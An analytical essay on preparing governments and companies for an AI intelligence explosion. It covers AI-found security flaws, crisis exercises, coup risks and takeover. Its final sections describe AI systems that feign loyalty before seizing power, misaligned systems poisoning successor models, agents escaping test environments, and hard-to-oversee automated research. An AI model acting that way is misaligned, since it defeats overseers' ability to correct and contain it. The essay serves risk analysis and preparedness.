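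Speed matters more in security than in mathematics because attackers can use AI too. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can exploit a flaw sooner after the first public hints of it, which leaves less time to release a fix (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). The known damage from the Glasswing flaws is limited so far. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 officially numbered flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

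### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose because they should also withstand quantum computers.

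The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and will not publish their methods. Both have also brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will move earlier.

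Outsiders therefore cannot check the findings as they could check the Riemann proof, and have to rely on the companies and on governments that know the details. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid. In US government warnings issued on 2 December, three agencies jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) adds that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect the type of mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so people who own bitcoin could not tell whether they had a problem.

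Secrecy probably did less harm here than it would have with ordinary software flaws. A maintainer needs the details of a flaw to fix it, but a bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The companies argue that publishing their methods could help attackers long before most organisations have switched.

Secrecy may not last long, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they had also proved the same theorem on the same day in November. A third could well make similar discoveries, and the joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". The longer an organisation puts off the switch, the more time someone else has to find the weaknesses and use them.

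### How far these cases can serve as a model

| | Mathematical proofs | Flaws in open-source software | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received them first | Usually everyone at once; for Yang–Mills, a committee of five | Maintainers, often volunteers | The US government |
| How fast people could check them | About a day for the logic of the largest proof; up to a month for the meaning of the Yang–Mills theorem | One report at a time | Unknown; outsiders cannot check |
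| What a delay cost | Later use of the ideas, and disputes over credit | A longer period in which attackers might use the flaw | More time for others to find the weaknesses before organisations switch |

A general explosion would probably be much harder to handle than the autumn's mathematics. Mathematicians could leave 700 papers unread for a year without endangering anyone, because nobody has to act on a theorem, but a government could not do the same with 700 weapon designs. Mathematicians had also posed most of the questions themselves and knew what the answers would mean. In other fields, AI might answer questions nobody had asked, and there would be no equivalent of Lean to check the answers.

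Software flaws did require action, but the security industry already had a routine for handling them. Someone maintains each program, and the remedy is usually a change to its code. For an entirely new technology, there may be no one clearly responsible, or no known remedy. Glasswing may, though, make the problem look worse than it would be elsewhere in software. Writing and testing patches is programming, which AI does well, so the backlog could shrink as quickly as it grew, unlike a backlog of clinical trials.

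The response in the cryptography case depended on having a replacement ready before AI found the weaknesses, and on two companies willing to cooperate with each other and with their government. During an intelligence explosion, several such discoveries could arrive in the same month, some with no replacement available. A company or government that wanted to exploit one would have no reason to announce it.

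## Which institutions would fall behind and what could speed them up

If several urgent discoveries arrived in the same month, parliaments, courts and regulators would still have to hold meetings, hear evidence and vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the strain by compressing the century since 1925, including its wars and political decisions, into ten years.

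At that speed, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. Governments set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. As the colonial empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

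Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the government would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. In the compressed version, the government has 31 hours for the whole crisis.

Ordinary procedures look just as slow when technology advances at ten times today's pace:

| Process | Length | Progress in the meantime, measured at today's pace |
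|---|---|---|
| Public notice of an American drug-advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Annual budget | 1 year | 10 years |
| Making a law | 2 years | 20 years |
| Term of office | 4 years | 40 years |
| Trials of a new drug in people, as in the earlier example | 5 years | 50 years |

Technology may not speed up this much, especially if researchers have to wait for experiments. But even at the more modest pace described earlier, about forty years of progress in ten, a four-year term would contain 16 years of change, roughly the time between the first iPad and the AI agents of 2026.

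### Why uneven speed does the damage

If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would take the same course in less time. Problems arise when some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as it did after 1925 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think.

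Institutions also learn by trial and error. A regulator typically sees a product cause harm, investigates, and changes the rules. If this takes three years and the product is obsolete after one, the new rule comes too late to help. Bodies that depend on negotiation between many parties, years of training, or watching what happens to people over time would probably fall furthest behind. These include treaty organisations, legislatures, professional schools and drug regulators. Central banks and computer emergency teams can already act overnight, so they would start from a better position.

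Uneven speed can also favour attackers over defenders. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 12 months to design a virus, which then takes three months to spread widely. Defenders need three months to design a vaccine and 12 months to make and administer it. Each side takes 15 months. If AI cuts both design stages to a week, the attack takes just over three months, but the defence still takes more than 12. The order in which new abilities arrive could widen the gap, for example if models became good at biology before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

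Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security, where attack and defence both consist largely of software. Chan and colleagues accept that human procedures could slow defenders down even there. The Glasswing backlog supports this, because AI found flaws far faster than people could confirm, report and fix them.

Some physical defences don't have to keep pace with new threats, because people can put them in place before they know what the threat is. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that track new pathogens. A lamp that works against most airborne viruses doesn't need a redesign when a new virus appears.

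### Decisions that could be hard to undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it could noticeably change how well the future goes. To meet their threshold, the decisions must change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best achievable civilisation. Nobody can calculate this, so the threshold is mainly an indication of how much they think is at stake.

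| Challenge | Why a mistake could be hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | A system that has copied itself widely and disabled the means of shutting it down can stop people from correcting it. |
| Highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones | Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with a loyal automated army no longer depends on supporters who might change sides. |
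| Locked-in values | A regime could keep staffing its bureaucracy with copies of one loyal AI model, so its officials would never change their minds. |
| Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences of their own | Companies could create vast numbers of them before society agrees on how to treat them, and would then have a financial interest in keeping the early rules. |
| Resources in space | Whoever claims them first could use the resulting wealth to keep others out. |
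| Competitive pressure | Countries that take shortcuts on safety get ahead, and more careful ones must copy them or lose influence. |
| Damage to public reasoning | People who learn to distrust every argument will also distrust those that could correct their mistakes. |
| Badly shared abundance | If most income comes from owning capital and land, people who own neither cannot regain influence by working hard. |

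MacAskill and Moorhouse add a category for challenges nobody has thought of yet, which they say might be most of the total. The challenges they name could arise at very different times. AI-generated propaganda is possible without further breakthroughs, but a race to settle other star systems would require many.

### Leaving the problems to superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that needs work now is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In their view, if alignment fails, AI takes over and the other challenges no longer matter. If it succeeds, superintelligent systems can help people solve the rest.

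MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until that AI arrives. They would also put off most work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both would probably come late in an intelligence explosion.

Other problems would arrive too early. AI could make false claims more persuasive before anyone had AI that could reliably protect public debate. A small group could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.

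Some opportunities would close before superintelligence could help. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could influence how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. They based this mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, so the date is uncertain. The last important agreement, they noted, had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which shows how much an early text can matter.

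Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, even with excellent advice. Presidents and chief executives serve for years at a time, so the people in charge during a short intelligence explosion would mostly be those already in office when it began. They would have little time to learn the subject.

Sharing agreements are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of controlling all the world's resources after an explosion, and an 80% chance of controlling none, would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, which is worth the same on average without the risk of ending up with nothing. Its rivals may prefer a guarantee for the same reason. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The main weakness of such agreements is that the winner might be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that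 making such promises credible is very difficult.

Governments can also postpone a challenge. For example, they could agree to temporarily ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would leave time to think about settlement with better AI advice.

These arguments show that some work can't wait, but not how to divide limited effort among so many problems. A health ministry preparing for engineered pathogens has a stronger claim on scarce staff than a foreign ministry planning for interstellar settlement, because the pathogens could arrive early. That changes if the foreign ministry can add a sentence to a treaty that diplomats are already negotiating.

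### What the public and the companies expect

Early preparation also needs political support, which is hard to win if voters do not expect anything dramatic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what American adults and Anthropic staff expect from AI. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

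| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030, on average | 28%, among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

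The two groups held similar views of what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed mainly about how capable and useful AI will be, and much less about what very capable AI would do to the labour market.

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. Its median result for 2030 was American economic growth of 5.4% a year using the public's answers and 17.1% using the staff's. These figures are the model's outputs, not the respondents' own forecasts. Even the lower one is well above the roughly 3% a year that the American economy grew between 1950 and 2020.

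The survey doesn't show which group is right. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, but people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. Many of the staff also do work that AI is unusually good at, and they profit if customers and investors share their views. Whichever group is right, a government whose voters expect AI to be able to do about a quarter of their work will struggle to justify emergency measures designed for AI that can do three quarters.

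### What crisis exercises have found

Anthropic (2026) published a list of research questions for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. One was "How do we run a 'fire drill' for an intelligence explosion?" The company wanted an exercise that would test how laboratory leaders, boards and governments make decisions.

The American research organisation RAND has run hundreds of related exercises, called "Day After" games, through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players face an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

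RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake. In the second round, an equally capable model appeared with few safeguards and with weights that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had held over a single company.

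The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no baseline assessment of which power grids, hospitals and other critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

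Other RAND games have pointed to similar gaps. After a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Sytsma (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every one, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has.

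That conclusion reflects what players and analysts believed after working through invented scenarios, and a game's designers decide how fast its economy collapses. Games are better evidence of missing preparations. If twenty senior officials in a game cannot say who has the authority to declare an emergency, they have exposed a real gap. The game provides much less evidence that filling the gap would have been enough to prevent disaster.

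The AI Futures Project has also produced a tabletop exercise for *AI 2027*, which Chan and colleagues cite when they recommend war games about an intelligence explosion. The group says tabletop exercises informed AI 2040's *Plan A*, its proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040. If an exercise follows one scenario, players may become good at handling only that scenario's timetable. Running the same crisis once over three months and once over five years would show which decisions depend on speed.

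A real fire drill would also have to measure response time. An organiser could send a company's duty officer an unannounced, simulated report that the pace of AI progress had tripled in a month, then record how many hours it took for the board to meet, for the responsible government official to hear about it, and for someone with legal authority to make a decision. Repeating the drill a year later would show whether the response had become faster. A tabletop discussion cannot measure these delays because the people who need to be reached are already in the room.

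### Faster government

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants who do sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful AI models, even though the public could. They suggest changing procurement rules, negotiating confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training staff before a crisis. Chan and colleagues also want governments to find safe ways to use AI in policymaking.

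AI would help most with reading, analysis and drafting. Suppose a law takes nine months of analysis and drafting and 15 months of consultation, hearings and votes. If AI cuts the nine months to one, the law takes 16 months instead of 24. If technology were advancing at ten times today's pace, over 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace would still happen before the law passed, down from 20. Going any faster would require shorter consultations or fewer votes, and those steps exist partly so that people can object to bad laws. A legislature could instead agree on a faster procedure for emergencies, with a later vote on whether to keep any law passed that way.

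The evidence that AI would improve decisions is promising but indirect. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Science* that found AI can help people find common ground when they deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted about two months. Neither study looked at officials under pressure. The second also shows that AI can change people's minds, which propagandists could use too.

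Leaders who have access to good advice may not take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already listen to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. An official who has used an AI system for two years, and has seen when it was right and wrong, has a better basis for trusting it in an emergency than one who is using it for the first time.

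### Plans and capacity built in advance

Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including cases that lead to mass job losses, international instability or a loss of control over AI. A plan saves time if it settles who decides, with what powers and on what evidence. The European exercises support this recommendation, since officials lost time because they had no agreed threshold.

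Choosing a threshold is hard because different measures of automation give different answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an intelligence explosion could officially "start" when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic had passed that point by May 2026 if the measure is who writes the code, but it was only about halfway there in August if the measure is how much work AI completes with only high-level supervision. A plan that doesn't specify the measure would leave officials arguing about definitions, as they did in the exercises.

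The most useful capacity against biological threats takes years to build. Chan and colleagues propose funding better medical countermeasures, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists stronger biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities a government would need. A health service could also prepare for clinical trials by maintaining a network of hospitals with trained staff and approved procedures, so that doctors could begin testing a promising treatment within days. The disease would still take as long to respond, but trials would start sooner, and the network would be just as useful in an ordinary pandemic.

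Wider access to defensive AI tools could also help. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society groups to have timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. In computer security, Project Glasswing has already tried early access on a large scale, and it left volunteer maintainers with more reports than they could handle. A small hospital with old software and no security staff would face the same problem. Along with the tool that finds the flaws, such organisations need tested patches, automatic installation or extra staff. Wider access also carries a risk, because attackers can use the same tools to find flaws.

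Anthropic also asks what crisis communications governments and companies would need, using the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as an analogy. A hotline might connect a company to a government, or two companies to each other. In the cryptography case, both companies told the US government before the public, so informal channels already exist. A formal channel would be more useful when the parties distrust each other or when the people who know whom to call are away.

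### Preparing without knowing which future will come

Many of these measures appear in a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. RAND argues that so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy has four parts:

- research on AI safety, tools that preserve people's ability to make their own choices, and ways to share the benefits of AI
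- the means to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, and to verify any international agreement
- an overhaul of national security institutions
- help for citizens, companies and governments to respond, including "break-glass" plans for a crisis

RAND compares seven strategies that the United States might eventually need: dominance over rivals, joint development with China, informal preparedness, a global moratorium, forcible suppression of foreign programmes, hardened settlements for survivors, and acceleration with little restraint. The right choice depends on how soon AI's dangers outweigh its benefits, whether people and AI can coexist stably, and whether countries can agree to hold back. It also depends on whether one country can gain a decisive lead and whether governments can suppress each other's programmes. For example, a voluntary moratorium will fail if countries cannot agree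 to hold back.

Keeping every option open has drawbacks. Spending to dominate rivals may destroy the trust a country would need to develop AI jointly with them. Waiting for more information can also mean choosing acceleration by default. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks US policy already resembles acceleration, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

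Other RAND papers reach similar advice through different reasoning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend concentrating on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret steps" that make sense under several strategies. Because these papers all come from RAND, their agreement adds less support than agreement among independent groups would.

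MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that planning for an intelligence explosion is worth the effort, even though the event is so unclear. They concede that nobody in 1925 could have predicted most of the challenges of the following century. But they argue that little would be lost by making many of the preparations if the explosion never came, and that waiting until it starts would be too late, like trying to buy home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door.

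The comparison with insurance is only partly convincing, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody knows the odds of an intelligence explosion. But planners don't need precise odds to justify a cheap measure. A $50 million programme of plans and drills with a one-in-five chance of being needed is worth the money if it would then prevent more than $250 million of harm. Disease surveillance and secure AI tools for civil servants are easier still to justify, because they would be useful even if no explosion happened. Expensive preparations for one scenario need much better evidence.

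The risk of bad rules is more serious. Early rules can last for decades, which is a reason to act early, but so can the mistakes in them. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Rules written in 2026 might also fit that year's AI systems and fail on later ones.

Conditional rules reduce this risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on claiming resources in space could apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Lawmakers could likewise tie emergency powers over AI to a measurable trigger and have them expire after six months unless the legislature renews them. Someone would still have to measure the trigger honestly, and a government that benefited from the powers might be tempted to declare it met.

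## Who would control the capability

An intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, though emergency plans tend to treat it as something that would reach a whole society at once. The people automating AI research would be the first to use the systems that do it, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. They find that current reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or do not specify which measurements companies must report.

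Companies already have their models for some time before the public does. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 but released only in June. Some later models may never come out. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that some staff consider certain internal models too powerful ever to release. A three-month delay matters little at today's pace, but if AI progress were ten times faster, it would put a company ahead of its customers by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

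### A company, or a few people in it

If two companies automate their research four months apart, and each then progresses ten times as fast as before, the first will have made what used to be 40 months of progress by the time the second starts. The gap between their systems will be ten times larger than the same delay would have produced before automation. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so a company four months behind could trail the leader by a similar gap in capability.

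The leader could use its advantage to stay ahead by spending its extra revenue on chips, lobbying for security rules that keep competitors out, or sabotaging their training runs. But the gap could also close on its own. If the leader's software reaches a ceiling six months after it automates its research, and the follower reaches the same ceiling four months later, the leader has less than a year to turn better AI into a more lasting advantage.

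Political power could be that advantage. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. Sufficiently advanced AI could do such people's work and never refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could help a small group, or even one person, to seize a country:

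- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company builds a hidden allegiance into its AI researchers, which pass it on to every system they design, including those that governments and armies later install.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, propaganda and political strategy.

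The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when those were enough to stop other forces from intervening.

A company might gain control without force, by outgrowing the rest of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company accounts for 1% of a national economy and doubles in size every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After about seven years it would make up more than half of the economy and could legally buy most of what it wanted. Davidson and colleagues mention this route without judging how likely it is. A government would have several years to tax the company or break it up, but would probably find this harder each year.

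The argument about coups depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning and hacking. The first two routes also require armies and ministries to adopt such systems widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. A company is also physically vulnerable because its data centres need electricity and the police can enter them. A government that knew about the plot could stop the company fairly easily until the company had armed machines on its side. Secrecy is therefore very important to the plot, and full automation would help to maintain it by removing the employees who might report the plan.

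### Open models and the law as checks

A small group would find it much harder to dominate if everyone else had similar AI. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Followers also benefit as training becomes more efficient. As of 2025, the compute needed to train a model to a given level was falling by a factor of three a year. Davidson and colleagues note that a dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups of developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since then. But they think the number of leading companies is more likely to shrink, because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

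Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful open models. Each proposal suits the company that made it. They also conflict, because making advanced abilities widely available to protect citizens from a would-be dictator may also give more people the ability to design a virus.

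A four-month gap is reassuring at today's pace, but in Davidson's 40% case it would amount to three years of progress. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it. If a university with a thousand chips and a company with a million used the same model, the company would have a thousand times as many artificial workers. Open models are therefore a better check on a slow explosion than on a fast one, and they work best when many groups have a lot of compute.

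Existing law provides another check. Staging a coup is a crime everywhere, and governments can search companies, sue them or block their products. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the US government intervened twice within five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. But the procedure was improvised. When Amazon had concerns about a model, it took them to the Treasury Secretary, who was already involved in the release of Anthropic's Mythos because large banks planned to use it (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). A system that depends on personal contacts could easily fail if the official contacted were complicit.

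Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that would make the legal check more reliable. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that loyalties hidden in one company's systems could not spread to every weapon. They would also ensure that nobody could personally direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers would train their systems to follow the law, search them for secret loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Chan and colleagues suggest that legislatures and courts could have their own AI tools for checking the executive. A powerful leader might remove some of these protections, but other people would see it happen and could object.

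### A state

A government could also take control. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, in which the state would combine development in one programme. This might make theft by foreign spies harder, but it would also remove the competition that limits how far any one company can get ahead. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising development unless necessary to reduce some other risk.

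Between countries, the concern is that a modest lead in AI could become a decisive military one. Chan and colleagues give the example of cyberwarfare. Two rival countries might have equally vulnerable military networks until one acquires AI that can, within a month, repair nearly all the flaws in its own networks and find those in its rival's. If the rival needs a year to do the same, the first country has eleven months in which it can shut down the rival's networks with little fear of a similar attack in return.

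A decisive advantage in cyberspace would not by itself give control over another country. A nuclear power with missiles on submarines could still threaten terrible damage after losing most of its networks. To escape that threat, whoever had the advantage would need new ways to find the submarines or intercept the missiles, and building those takes factories and testing as well as good designs.

A rival that expects to be helpless in a year might act now, while its chances are best, even if the leading country has no intention of attacking. The leader cannot easily reassure the rival, since a promise made today does not bind a government that will soon have nothing to fear. Secrecy makes this worse, because a rival that cannot see inside the leader's laboratories may assume that the systems there are more advanced than they are.

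*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes using this danger as a deterrent. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and so should be deterred from trying. The rivals could begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, and recommends that states make their threats clear and build data centres far from cities.

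Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe. A software intelligence explosion would need no new buildings, so satellite photographs of the data centre might look the same before and after it began. A state that attacked on every suspicion would start needless conflicts, but one that waited for proof could act too late. AI research also becomes automated gradually, so there is no obvious threshold for acting.

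Sabotage might also fail. A company that kept copies of its models elsewhere could resume work on other chips, and an airstrike on the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that a threat can deter even if it is not certain to succeed. A government that sees a 30% chance of losing a $100 billion data centre may well prefer to negotiate. This argument is plausible for a slow build-up, but less so for an explosion that ends within three months, before rivals have agreed on what they are seeing.

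Faster AI progress need not make countries less secure. Chan and colleagues note that better capabilities could improve stability in fields where defence has the advantage. If AI made software almost free of flaws, for example, neither side could achieve much with a cyberattack. The technology could also spread so quickly that no one gains a decisive lead.

### No one

Companies and governments can control AI only if it does what they want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by people and takeover by AI as separate dangers, but the first could lead to the second. A ruler who has replaced soldiers and advisers with AI has no people left to keep that AI in check. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup could succeed with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power for themselves.

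*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the most pessimistic view. MIRI's researchers think superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals of its own, and that current methods would very likely give it the wrong ones. They expect this to cause human extinction. Their argument depends most on the claim about wrong goals, which nobody can yet test on a superintelligent system. But some people at AI companies share the worry. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), one insider wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems more capable than people, said that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

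Automated research would make mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers runs 20 million AI researchers, the central estimate described earlier. Each person would have to supervise 10,000 of them, with less than three seconds per working day for each. In practice, people would read summaries written by other AI systems.

People would also lose the skill to check the work. Researchers learn to recognise a bad result by running experiments, misreading some of them and finding out why. Someone who has only ever approved an agent's experiments may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of its codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The engineers who supervise Claude learned to program before it wrote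 most of the code, but their successors may not have.

A flaw in one generation of AI could pass to the next. If 95% of what the developers intended carries over from each system to its successor, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) remains after ten generations. An intelligence explosion could run through ten generations quickly, without any single step looking alarming.

The calculation assumes that each system learns its goals only from its immediate predecessor, that every generation loses the same share, and that nobody repairs any of the loss. If developers instead compared every new system with the original instructions, the errors would not compound, and the tenth generation could still retain 95% of the original goals. If checks repaired four fifths of each loss, about 90% would remain after ten generations. The calculation also treats goals as a quantity that shrinks evenly, although losing one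 essential instruction could matter more than losing a hundred minor ones.

Deliberate interference could be worse than gradual loss. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. A scheming executive could use the same mechanism to spread secret loyalties. A system acting to preserve its own goals would try to copy them perfectly, so the flaw might not fade or vary in a way that reveals it. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents acted outside the test environments their developers had tried to confine them to. None escaped permanently, but more capable agents might be harder to contain.

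The best reason for optimism is that AI could automate safety research too. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, AI agents made far more progress than two human researchers on supervising a stronger model. If safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, developers might find and fix flaws as quickly as new ones appear. AI agents could also do tedious checks that no company would pay people to do, such as searching every item of training data for signs of tampering.

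This helps least with problems where success is hardest to measure. The agents in the experiment had a clear measure of success, but nobody knows how to measure whether a system smarter than its examiners has the right goals. Chan and colleagues describe reliable AI oversight as unsolved and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A company could reduce the risk by having several independently trained models check each other, or by using an older model that people understand better. It would also have to give safety work enough compute, but a company in a close race might prefer to use that compute to make its models more capable.

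### Income and political weight

Even if AI does what its owners want and no one stages a coup, most people could lose influence if employers no longer needed their labour. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's economic output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human work. If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, much of that money would go to the owners of chips, models, robots and land instead.

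Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 50. AI then triples output to 300, but labour's share falls to 10%, so workers receive 30, which is 40% less than before. Restoring their old income would take only 20 units, or about 7% of what the owners receive, so the difficulty would be political rather than economic.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even slow improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including the influence they have through voting and consumer choice. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from taxes on workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If it raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies. Strikes would no longer be a threat, and a government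 with automated police would have less to fear from protests.

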